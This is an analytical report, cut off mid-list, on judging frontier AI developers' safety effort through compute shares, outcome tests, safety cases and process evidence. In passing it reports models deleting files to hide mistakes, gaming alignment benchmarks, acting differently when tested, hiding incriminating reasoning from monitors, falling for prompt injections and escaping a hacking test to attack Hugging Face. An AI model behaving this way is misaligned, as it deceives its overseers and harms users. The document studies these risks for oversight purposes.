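# Input metrics and outcome evidence for judging AI developers' safety effort

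## What can be measured about a developer's safety effort

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They employ researchers to study how their models could cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of that work concerns alignment, making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend. Nearly all of this work happens in private, but regulators, investors and prospective employees have to judge how seriously each company takes it.

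Any AI developer can say that it takes safety seriously, so the statement doesn't help an outsider tell developers apart. A vague quantity helps only slightly more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic, which he runs, has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI risks, addressing them and informing the public about them. He gave no number, and a rival could publish the same sentence. According to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the problem is general, and companies' claims about the danger of losing control of AI systems are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

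### The chain from inputs to outcomes

Evaluators of public programmes often describe a programme as a chain of inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes, and this fits safety work well enough. Inputs are money, staff and computing power. Activities are what people do with those resources, such as running experiments. Outputs are the products of the work, such as a paper, a tool or a test report. Outcomes are changes in the risk itself, such as fewer or less severe harmful actions by a model. Process evidence is separate from the chain and covers how a developer makes decisions, including who can stop a training run or a release, on what grounds, and whether they have ever done so.

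In a hypothetical project, a developer assigns 10 researchers and a stock of chips to the problem of models taking harmful actions nobody requested, such as deleting files to hide a mistake. The team runs 40 experiments, publishes three papers and gives its colleagues a new training method. The old model took a harmful action in 4 of every 1,000 test runs, and the next model, which the developer trains with the new method, does so in 1 of every 1,000.

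| Link | In the project | Who can see it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 10 researchers, a stock of chips | Managers and finance staff; outsiders only if the developer publishes figures or admits an auditor | From the first budget |
| Activities | 40 experiments | The team and its colleagues; an outside assessor with internal access | Week by week |
| Outputs | Three papers, one training method | Anyone can read the papers; only insiders know whether the company uses the method | Months later |
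| Outcomes | Harmful actions fall from 4 to 1 per 1,000 test runs | The developer's testers; outsiders who can run the tests themselves | Once the next model exists, and later still for real use |
| Process evidence | Whether anyone could have held the old model back | The people in the room; an assessor who can read the records | At each decision |

Safety staff and computing power may not go towards safety research. Ten researchers on the safety payroll may spend half the year making the product refuse fewer harmless requests, which pleases customers but does little about deleted files. Computing power is an even more ambiguous measure, because a developer can use it for safety without doing research. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes a system that watches what models do. Such monitoring may well prevent harm, but it yields no new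 training method, and the 20 per cent overhead is separate from the 20 per cent of its computing power that OpenAI pledged to alignment research in 2023.

Outsiders seldom get input figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, is an exception. It proposed three public measures: how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how a company allocates its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's own estimate that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development during one week in July.

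A developer can run forty experiments and produce nothing. Some good-faith experiments fail, and a count of experiments gives an afternoon's rerun the same weight as a two-month study. Other work succeeds but stays secret. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI systems speed up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder for others to check. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions on the ground that the details could help other developers go faster. A developer could give the same reason for keeping secret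 a training method that makes models both safer and more useful.

A paper doesn't reduce risk until someone acts on it. The training team may find the new method too slow and drop it, or the next model may go wrong in ways the three papers did not cover. Counting outputs also misses differences in quality, as reviews of two Anthropic risk reports show. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of one report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and framing of a survey on model use. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

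The fall from 4 to 1 harmful actions per 1,000 runs describes behaviour in tests, not the outcome itself. If the developer ran the new model only 1,000 times, a model no better than the old one would show at most one harmful action about 9 per cent of the time. With 10,000 runs, and 10 harmful actions where the old rate would give 40, chance is not a serious explanation. The model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave better there than elsewhere, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. The number of harmful actions can also rise while the rate falls. If customers run the old model a million times and the new one ten million times, harmful actions rise from 4,000 to 10,000.

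These numbers don't show whether anyone at the company could have refused to release the old model. An outsider needs process evidence to judge that, and Anthropic recently supplied some. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had postponed pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones. A delay sets a company back, which makes it better evidence than a statement of values. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter piece, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin. Its author still believes that the schedule did change, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where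 a false statement carries legal risk.

Access can narrow the gap. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, in October Anthropic gave six METR employees access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, and the right to publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks the companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised.

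### Effort and safety

Money spent, experiments run and releases refused are measures of what a developer did. How dangerous its models are also depends on how hard the problem was and on luck. Suppose a company's model works alone for days with access to customers' email and bank accounts. Without safety work, it would take harmful actions in 40 of every 1,000 runs. After two years of heavy spending, the rate is 4 in 1,000. A competitor does no safety work on a model that only summarises documents, and its rate is 2 in 1,000. The competitor has the safer product even though the first company tried far harder. The rates, and how bad each harmful action would be, matter more for a decision about today's products. Someone deciding which company to trust with next year's more capable model has reason to look at effort, because the competitor has never had to solve a difficult safety problem.

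Luck affects a developer's safety record most when accidents are rare. If a careless developer has a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident each year and a careful one has a 1 per cent chance, their chances of going three years without one are 73 per cent and 97 per cent respectively. An outsider who at first thought a company equally likely to be careless or careful should, after three years without a serious accident, put the chance that it is careful at only 57 per cent.

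People also disagree about how much a developer's effort can reduce the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but says the essay does not explain why Amodei believes his company can safely build far more powerful ones. If that doubt is justified, a developer could do everything well and still be dangerous, and no measure of its effort would reveal the danger.

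### Who uses the evidence

A regulator may have to decide whether a developer can release a model. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a scheme Amodei has suggested, in which a model that reaches a defined level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or go into use. That scheme requires evidence about outcomes, while other proposals concern inputs. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that would require developers to devote a minimum share of computing power to transparent safety research. An auditor must decide whether to vouch for a developer's own account, and Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling company would find hard to game.

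The first of the 88 risk factors that Anthropic's prospectus lists for investors is that its models have behaved in unintended and misaligned ways and may do so again, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The company's spending on preventing this is harder to find. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the filing that serving customers took $2.4 billion of an $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest appears as a combined figure for training, research and internal use, with no separate line for safety.

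Employees use the evidence when they choose where to work and whether to stay. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that rivals grew interested in the practice once candidates told them this. Rival developers also have to decide whether to copy a safeguard or match a pause, and they need detail to copy a safeguard. Cotra says that researchers at AI companies do read one another's risk reports for this purpose, but that the reports are seldom detailed enough to help much.

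### Why the question is pressing

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. METR's eleven-week investigation gives the best outside estimate of the effect at one company, Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Employees with access to the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but this figure deserves less weight because it comes from informal polls and interviews.

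To the extent that AI systems can do alignment research, a developer with so much machine labour can move it between making models more capable and aligning them without hiring anyone. It has to choose the split repeatedly while competing with other developers. In the July week that Anthropic reported, AI-driven research and development took about 12 per cent of its research computing power, twice the share of safety work, though the two categories may overlap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. On that reading, every hour of machine labour that goes to alignment puts the company at a commercial disadvantage.

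Gan, an economist, has modelled how a developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the baseline, a policy that takes computing power from customers and concentrates the extra safety research early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. Where the danger starts out smaller, the probability falls from 25 to 14 per cent. The model assumes, rather than tests, that safety research builds knowledge which reduces later danger. If that assumption holds, the figures indicate how much the division of computing power could affect the risk.

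### Safety cases, Goodhart's law and three positions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, breaks it into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument that links the two. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer typically prepares the safety case before a major decision, such as a release, and an independent third party reviews it. The paper notes that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. In the invented project, the claim might be that the new model, as a coding assistant, takes harmful actions in fewer than 2 of every 1,000 tasks. The test runs are the evidence. The difficult part is the argument, which has to explain why real tasks resemble the tests.

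Goodhart's law holds that a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about British monetary policy in 1975. If a regulator rewarded the number of safety papers, a safety team could split three papers into six. If the regulator rewarded the share of computing power spent on safety, a developer could count capability work in its safety budget. This would be a form of safetywashing, which means presenting capability progress or unrelated work as safety progress. A developer can also achieve a low rate of harmful actions in tests by training the model on those tests.

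People disagree about what outsiders should examine to judge a developer's safety effort. Some say outsiders should audit spending, staff and computing power, because these exist from the first day and a company cannot do serious safety work without them. Others say they should judge developers by results, because resources protect nobody unless they reduce risk. A third group says they should inspect decisions and procedures, because a large budget and good test scores don't help if nobody in the company can stop a dangerous release.

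## The case for auditing spending, staff and compute

People who want to audit inputs often argue that AI developers give safety too little priority. The University of Oxford (2024) quoted Jan Brauner, a co-author of a May 2024 *Science* paper on extreme AI risks, as saying that the AI world was pushing capabilities ever further, "with safety and ethics as an afterthought". Auditors can check whether that is true of a particular company by examining its budgets, staff lists and computing records. Several groups have gone further and specified what share safety should get.

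### The proposed shares

The best-known figure comes from the *Science* paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. In it, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) ask large technology firms and public research funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on a list of research problems and on safe and ethical use. They describe this as comparable to spending on capabilities, but give no calculation for the fraction. The October 2023 preprint already included the call, and the technology news site The Decoder covered the preprint at the time.

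The list of research problems is broad, and includes interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), ways to reduce bias, and defences against AI-enabled attacks. A developer could therefore count towards the third a good deal of work that has little to do with keeping control of its models. As evidence that safety is neglected, the paper cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern it. That estimate covers publications across the whole field, so it is a poor guide to any one company's budget.

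The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from China and the West, made a similar call at a meeting in Oxford. IDAIS (2023) asked leading developers to commit at least "one third of their AI R&D" spending to safety, and governments to put at least as large a share into research at universities and non-profits. The two calls are not independent, since Turing Award winner Andrew Yao co-wrote the *Science* paper and the group's website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists him among the Oxford signatories.

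The most detailed recent proposal, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), would have the American government require companies to devote a minimum share of all their computing power to safety research. The minimum would start at about 5 per cent, low enough that the group would accept the loss if companies in effect used it all for capabilities. It could later rise to about 25 per cent. In the full version of the proposal, another 70 per cent would have to serve outside customers.

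A press release in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?* describes the *Science* proposal as one third of companies' "budgets", omitting the words "AI R&D". Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year, all on computing power, with $6 billion going to research and development and $4 billion to serving customers. One third of its total budget is about $3.3 billion, compared with $2 billion for one third of its R&D budget.

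| Proposal | Minimum for safety | Cost to this company |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues; IDAIS | One third of AI research and development | $2.0 billion |
| Press release on Scimex | One third of the whole budget | $3.3 billion |
| AI Futures Project, at the start | 5 per cent of all computing power | $0.5 billion |
| AI Futures Project, later | 25 per cent of all computing power | $2.5 billion |

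Under the last rule, safety would take five-sixths of the company's research budget, because setting aside $7 billion for customers would leave only $3 billion for research of every kind. Anthropic's 6 per cent estimate for one week in July was safety's share of research computing power only. Gan cites an estimate that research took about 60 per cent of Anthropic's computing spending in 2025. If that proportion still held in July, safety had less than 4 per cent of the total, below even the AI Futures Project's starting minimum.

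Others would settle for disclosure. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, urged companies to publish how they divide computing power among tasks, though its examples of tasks do not include safety research. It opposes making this disclosure compulsory, but wants a federal agency to write guidelines on dividing resources between capability research and work on alignment, monitoring and control. Gan points out that the accord six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no share for safety research.

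In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025), of the Berlin think tank KIRA Center, calls for public funding of alignment research. He argues that politicians have little to gain from regulating AI while the public pays it little attention, but that research on controlling powerful systems is cheap and hard to make partisan. His back-of-the-envelope figure for world spending on alignment is under $400 million a year. He estimates that this would rise almost tenfold if 11 countries that have or plan AI safety institutes gave 1 per cent of their public research spending to a Global Alignment Fund. Even a failed effort would be useful in his view, because governments would learn that the problem may be unsolvable. Actual public spending is far smaller than he proposes. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* describes a British-led fund worth about $20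 million, a twentieth of Fox's upper estimate for current world spending.

### What an auditor can check in advance

A developer's budget exists before its AI model does, so outsiders can audit safety spending before any accident happens. That matters a great deal if the feared accident is irreversible, because an accident record would then come too late. Checking early is also useful because, in Gan's model, safety work done early protects more of the period ahead than the same work done late. A developer that spends nothing on safety until December can report the same annual share as one that spends evenly through the year, but quarterly figures would show the difference by April.

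Spending, staff and compute can be measured before a disaster, which makes them better evidence than a clean accident record. But safety tests and records of decisions also exist before a disaster, and timing favors inputs over tests only while there is no model to test.

Developers also have more control over their budgets than over their results, so a company can commit a share of its resources to safety but can't honestly promise that its researchers will solve alignment by a given date. Bengio and colleagues say they do not know whether technical work can solve such problems in time. OpenAI's 2023 pledge, whatever its later history, was for 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. An auditor could check that against the company's records if it kept the right kind. However, Anthropic says in its registration statement, which Gan quotes, that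 it plans and assesses its computing power as a single pool rather than by individual workload, and its 6 per cent estimate relied on best-effort labels.

### Cost and expertise

Spending on safety is harder to fake than a statement of concern, which a careless company can issue as easily as a careful one. A careful company that spends two billion dollars on computing power for safety research gets research it wants, but a careless one would rather have used that computing power to train a stronger model. The argument is weaker where safety research also improves the product, because a developer that would have done the work anyway has given up nothing to earn its reputation.

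An auditor should also find out what a company cut to give safety research more computing power. Gan's baseline allocates 50 per cent of computing power to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to serving customers. Suppose the safety share rises to 15 per cent. If the extra ten points come from serving customers, capability research continues at the same pace. If they come from capability research, that research runs about 11 per cent slower on the model's assumptions. Safety researchers then have more time before each new level of capability, but the company is also exposed to the dangers of the current level for longer. The company would report 15 per cent in either case, so an auditor cannot tell from the safety figure alone which activity was cut.

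An auditor can check a developer's bill for computing power without knowing how to align a model. The AI Futures Project also sees a political advantage in a compute rule, because it would apply to every frontier developer equally, and officials who let a favoured company break it would be easier to catch than officials who skewed a subjective judgement about risk.

Gan's model offers some support for the idea that a regulator can set a share for safety research without understanding the science. The regulator in the model must choose a fixed rule for dividing computing power before learning which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. In the ten where safety research does not also advance capabilities, the chosen rule raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points over the best fixed rule that an informed regulator could pick from the same options. When safety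 research might also advance capabilities, the gap can reach 5.9 points. The probability of catastrophe can still be very high under either rule. In one case, where the danger continues after AI development reaches its endpoint, it stays above 99 per cent under the chosen rule.

An auditor does not need to know how well safety research works, but does need to know whether it is also capability research. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find this very hard to judge, because companies know more than regulators do and most research mixes safety and capability work. It therefore proposes making companies publish the code and results from their safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used the share for capability research would then pay the full cost and give its competitors the benefit. Auditors could mostly check whether the company had published the work, rather than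 decide what it was for. But a company may keep its best production code out of experiments it has to publish, which would make the findings less relevant to its real models. The group is unsure how much openness to require.

### A floor under competition

Safety research is partly a public good because it also benefits people who did not pay for it. A published method for catching harmful behaviour is useful to every developer, and a disaster at one company could damage them all. The Chinese text of the Oxford statement describes AI safety as a common global interest that deserves public and private investment. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, reproduces the text.

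Two hypothetical firms illustrate the difficulty. Each can spend $1 billion on safety or keep the money. Every billion either firm spends is worth $0.6 billion to each firm, through shared findings and a lower chance of a disaster that would hurt both. The table shows each firm's net gain in billions of dollars.

| | Firm B spends | Firm B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A spends | A: +0.2, B: +0.2 | A: −0.4, B: +0.6 |
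| Firm A cuts | A: +0.6, B: −0.4 | A: 0, B: 0 |

Firm A is $0.4 billion better off if it cuts safety spending, whatever Firm B does. The same is true for Firm B, so both cut and neither gains anything. If both had spent, each would have gained $0.2 billion. A floor, or minimum that binds both firms, gets them this better result without requiring them to trust each other. Regulators already impose similar floors on health insurers and nursing homes.

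The conclusion depends on the $0.6 billion figure. If each billion a firm spent on safety earned it more than $1 billion, perhaps because customers pay extra for a reliable model, the firm would spend the money without a rule. If each billion were worth less than $0.5 billion to each firm, both would lose money under the floor, though the public might still gain.

A floor also has to bind every serious competitor. A third firm outside it could benefit from the other two firms' research without paying for any. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could keep domestic rules in place for a limited time without losing its lead, since it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up even if American development stopped. Firms covered by the floor could also cheat. A firm that relabels $1 billion of ordinary product work as safety research gets the same payoff as a firm that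 cuts its safety spending, while its accounts show full compliance.

### Why a low figure is more informative than a high one

Serious safety research on large models requires researchers and chips, but having them does not guarantee good work. A developer can spend a third of its research budget on weak projects, and a smaller team with better ideas may reduce risk more. People who favour input audits can accept this and still treat a very low share of spending on safety as stronger evidence against a developer than a high share is in its favour.

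Suppose that 100 of 200 developers do serious safety work. Of these, 95 report a safety share above 5 per cent and five report less. Of the other 100, 50 report more than 5 per cent, through padding or poor projects, and 50 report less. Without seeing the share, an outsider would give any developer a 50 per cent chance of being serious. A high share raises that chance to 66 per cent, and a low one cuts it to 9 per cent. If the careless developers learn that people are watching the figure, and 90 of them report a high share, then a high share provides almost no information, because it raises the chance only to 51 per cent. A low share still cuts it to 33 per cent.

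The people who propose shares generally don't consider them enough. Bengio and colleagues also want developers to make safety cases and to give outside auditors access from the start of a model's development. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require developers to show their national authorities that their systems will not cross agreed red lines. The AI Futures Project calls compute shares an imperfect proxy and would prefer a ceiling on assessed risk, if competent assessors existed.

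Olson (2026) writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She says the staffing figures behind this claim are a rough estimate, and a headcount leaves out any safety research that AI systems do.

Low figures can have innocent explanations too. A company whose model only summarises documents may need little safety research, and one that defines safety work narrowly will look worse than one that defines it broadly. A safety share can also fall even as the absolute amount grows. If a developer's computing power doubles in six months, as it does in Gan's scenario, and its safety share falls from 5 to 3 per cent, safety researchers have 20 per cent more computing power. Capability researchers may have gained far more, so an auditor needs the absolute amounts as well as the shares.

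## The case for judging developers by results

Suppose two developers each spend $3 billion a year on research, and each cuts its model's harmful actions from 40 to 4 in every 1,000 runs. The first spends $1 billion on this work, while the second finds a cheaper method and spends only $200 million. If a rule required a third of research spending to go to safety, the second company would have to spend another $800 million, useful or not, even though both companies' customers face the same risk. The rule would penalise the second company for its efficiency and encourage it to waste money. A rule based on results would pass both companies or fail both.

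The share of computing power a developer uses for safety has the same flaw as a metric. If OpenAI's engineers learned to run its monitoring system on half the computing power, that share would fall, but nobody would be less safe.

Some safety gains may never appear in a safety budget. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment partly to the mix of data in pre-training and to changes in how it graded the model during reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks. An accountant could reasonably record both as costs of building the model rather than as safety spending.

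Developers also know more than regulators about which methods work, and that knowledge changes quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) alone to contain highly capable models. A regulator who had set a minimum spend on sandboxes in June would have written that reliance into law. But OpenAI made the same mistake despite its inside knowledge, so the episode only weakly supports trusting a firm's choice of method. It better supports checking the result, because a break-in counts against a company however much it spent on sandboxes.

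### Regulatory markets

If government sets the result and lets companies choose the method, somebody still has to check that they achieve the result. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a way to do this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and returned to it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

In this scheme, government first sets an outcome, which can be a number or a principle. One example, from banking, is a threshold for consumers' access to credit. Government then licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits. These regulators turn the outcome into technical requirements and sell their services to AI companies. They can write rules, monitor compliance and punish violations, as a public agency would, or invent new methods that use AI. Government supervises them, and each keeps its licence only if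 it shows that its approach achieves the outcome. The regulators compete for customers, but not over how far they achieve the outcome, because government sets that level for all of them.

Suppose AI agents may make at most one unauthorised payment in every 10,000. One private regulator requires a person to approve every payment above $500, and another requires a second AI model to check all of them. A developer with a few large clients may prefer human approval, while one with millions of small customers may find it unworkable. Government needs a reliable count of unauthorised payments, but it doesn't need to know which method is better.

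Companies that choose and pay their own regulator may shop for a lenient one. The threat of losing its licence deters a regulator from being lenient only where the government can observe the outcome. The government could detect too many unauthorised payments within weeks, but if the outcome were a rare disaster, a lax regulator might keep its licence for decades.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the idea as one of its largest inspirations and relies on competition among private bodies to discover new ways of governing with advanced AI. A California bill, SB 813, proposed a related system.

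OpenAI's leaders have since suggested a standard that also depends on results. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed limit on capability. At the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They don't specify who would judge the safeguards, how to enforce the limits, or what part governments would play, so each developer could end up deciding for itself whether its safeguards are adequate.

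### Findings that others can reproduce

At a minimum, outsiders can ask a developer to publish findings that other researchers can reproduce. For example, a developer might report that a training method cuts harmful actions by three-quarters. If outside researchers apply the method to openly available models and see a similar fall, the finding is unlikely to be a quirk of one model or an error in one company's code. Researchers can run this test without access to the developer.

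Outsiders cannot always reproduce a published result. OpenAI wants to base its capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. OpenAI has published the history of its models' scores, but InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that the scores come from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories.

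A test that an outside firm helps to run is more persuasive. Gray Swan, which builds automated attacks on AI systems, worked with OpenAI on a test of 1,810 prompt injections, which are malicious instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's own test of similar attacks, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of the time. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed is about 3 per cent. The two tests use different attacks, so the results don't contradict each other, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's internal result would think Astra was harder to fool than it was in the test with Gray Swan.

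### Tests before and after a safeguard

A measured fall in harmful behaviour is a more ambitious result, because it concerns the developer's own model, but it is easy to misread if the developer tests only once. Suppose a tester asks two models for help in making a dangerous virus, and each gives useful help in 2 per cent of cases. One model knows very little biology. The other would help in 80 per cent of cases without its refusal training and filter. Customers face the same risk from both models today, but someone who stole the knowledgeable model or got past its safeguards would get far more help from it. If the tester examined the models only without safeguards, the knowledgeable one would look unfit for release even if its safeguards worked well.

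In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, argue for testing models both before and after safeguards are added. They examined leading developers' safety disclosures and found that companies rarely tested both versions, that test methods were not standardised, and that reported results were often too vague to inform policy. They want the law to require companies to disclose capabilities at both stages to approved government bodies. Restricting the details to those bodies makes sense, since attackers could use a public account of what models can do without safeguards to decide which ones are worth breaking into.

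OpenAI's results for Astra include a partial comparison of this kind. The company tested its models in realistic email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales applications, and counted how often the models caused an unintended outcome, such as leaking data or making an unauthorised purchase. It deliberately made the tasks hard, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but left a safe way to complete each one. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions for when the model should stop and ask the user for approval.

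| Share of tasks with a misaligned outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy, the default for users | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The fall from 18.8 to 3.4 per cent, or about 82 per cent, is a difference between two models rather than a change in one model after a safeguard was added. OpenAI trained Astra to take care with consequential actions, but Astra is also more capable than Sol, and these figures don't show how much of the fall came from each. To find out, OpenAI would have to train another Astra without the safety work, which would be very expensive.

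The confirmation policy cut Sol's rate of bad outcomes by more than half but barely reduced Astra's. OpenAI's table gives neither the number of tasks nor a margin of error. With 500 tasks, Astra's two rates would correspond to 17 and 15 bad outcomes, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gap between Sol's 94 and Astra's 17 would be far too large to attribute to chance.

The fall from 8.0 to 3.0 per cent matters most to users because they get the policy by default. The improvement was uneven. With the policy on, neither model took any destructive actions. Unauthorised transactions fell from 7.4 to 4.3 per cent of the relevant tests and data leaks from 8.8 to 4.5 per cent, so Astra still made a serious mistake in roughly one of every 23 tests of each kind. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, but the same rates would be alarming in ordinary use.

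To approximate ordinary use more closely, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra in place of Sol. Astra received about 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misaligned behaviour, which is a substantial improvement but smaller than the 82 per cent. OpenAI identified the behaviour by examining the models' written reasoning, and it found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the fall could therefore come from reasoning that reveals less. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI would have had to correct significant failures in the short time between the two releases.

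Even so, a company that publishes rates like these gives outsiders something to check next time, as long as they compare results from the same test. On 22 September OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests and added Astra's scores on the new versions in an appendix. Comparing a later model's score on a new version with Astra's score on the old one would be meaningless.

### How a safety case works

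A safety case is the most ambitious of these results because it has to cover a whole training run or deployment, while a test result covers one behaviour under one set of conditions. Researchers began to adapt the method to frontier AI in 2024. Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it would behave well even though it could do harm, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. AISI wrote in its plans that year that capability tests were enough for some severe risks, including irreversible loss of control, because existing models lacked the necessary abilities. It set out to sketch safety cases for more advanced future models.

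It has since become harder to argue that a model is safe because it is unable to cause serious harm. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, which means that with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A safety case for Astra would have to argue that controls or the model's own behaviour prevent the harm.

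According to Anthropic's sketches of possible safety cases, a case would ideally conclude with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, and a full case could run to hundreds of pages. A much smaller hypothetical case, for releasing an agent that pays invoices, illustrates the parts. The developer's top claim is that the agent will make, on average, no more than one unauthorised payment for every 10,000 invoices, and the developer divides this claim into three sub-claims.

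| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts an unauthorised payment on at most 1 invoice in 1,000 | 4 attempts in a test of 10,000 invoices, some of them forged | Real invoices are no more deceptive, and the agent acts the same outside tests | A new kind of forgery that fools the agent more often |
| A separate program blocks at least 90 per cent of those attempts | The program blocked 470 of 500 staged payments | The agent's real mistakes are as easy to catch as the staged ones | A forgery that fools both the agent and the program |
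| The agent cannot move money without passing the program | Security testers searched for two weeks and found no other route | Nobody gives the agent wider access later | A single payment that reaches the bank unchecked |

In this argument, the loss rate is the rate of unauthorised attempts multiplied by the share of attempts the program lets through. If the agent attempts an unauthorised payment on 1 invoice in 1,000 and the program lets through a tenth of the attempts, 1 invoice in 10,000 leads to a loss. Both measured rates are subject to chance. Four attempts in 10,000 invoices are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9 in 1,000 (a one-sided 95 per cent limit), and 470 blocks out of 500 attempts are compatible with a true blocking rate as low as about 92 per cent.

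A reviewer would do better to question the assumptions than the arithmetic. Suppose the forgeries that fool the agent usually fool the program too, so the program blocks only 30 per cent of real attempts. Losses then rise to as many as 7 in every 10,000 invoices, seven times the claimed limit, although every test result in the table is still true. Because the developer wrote the assumption down, the reviewer knows to ask for a test of the program on the agent's own mistakes rather than staged ones. The reviewer would not have known to ask if the developer had said only that the agent had passed its safety tests. The case also covers only invoice payments, so the developer would need a new one before letting the agent run a payroll.

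Claims about misalignment divide up in much the same way. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors whose work is to complement its safety cases, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards;
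- demanding tests do not draw out such behaviour;
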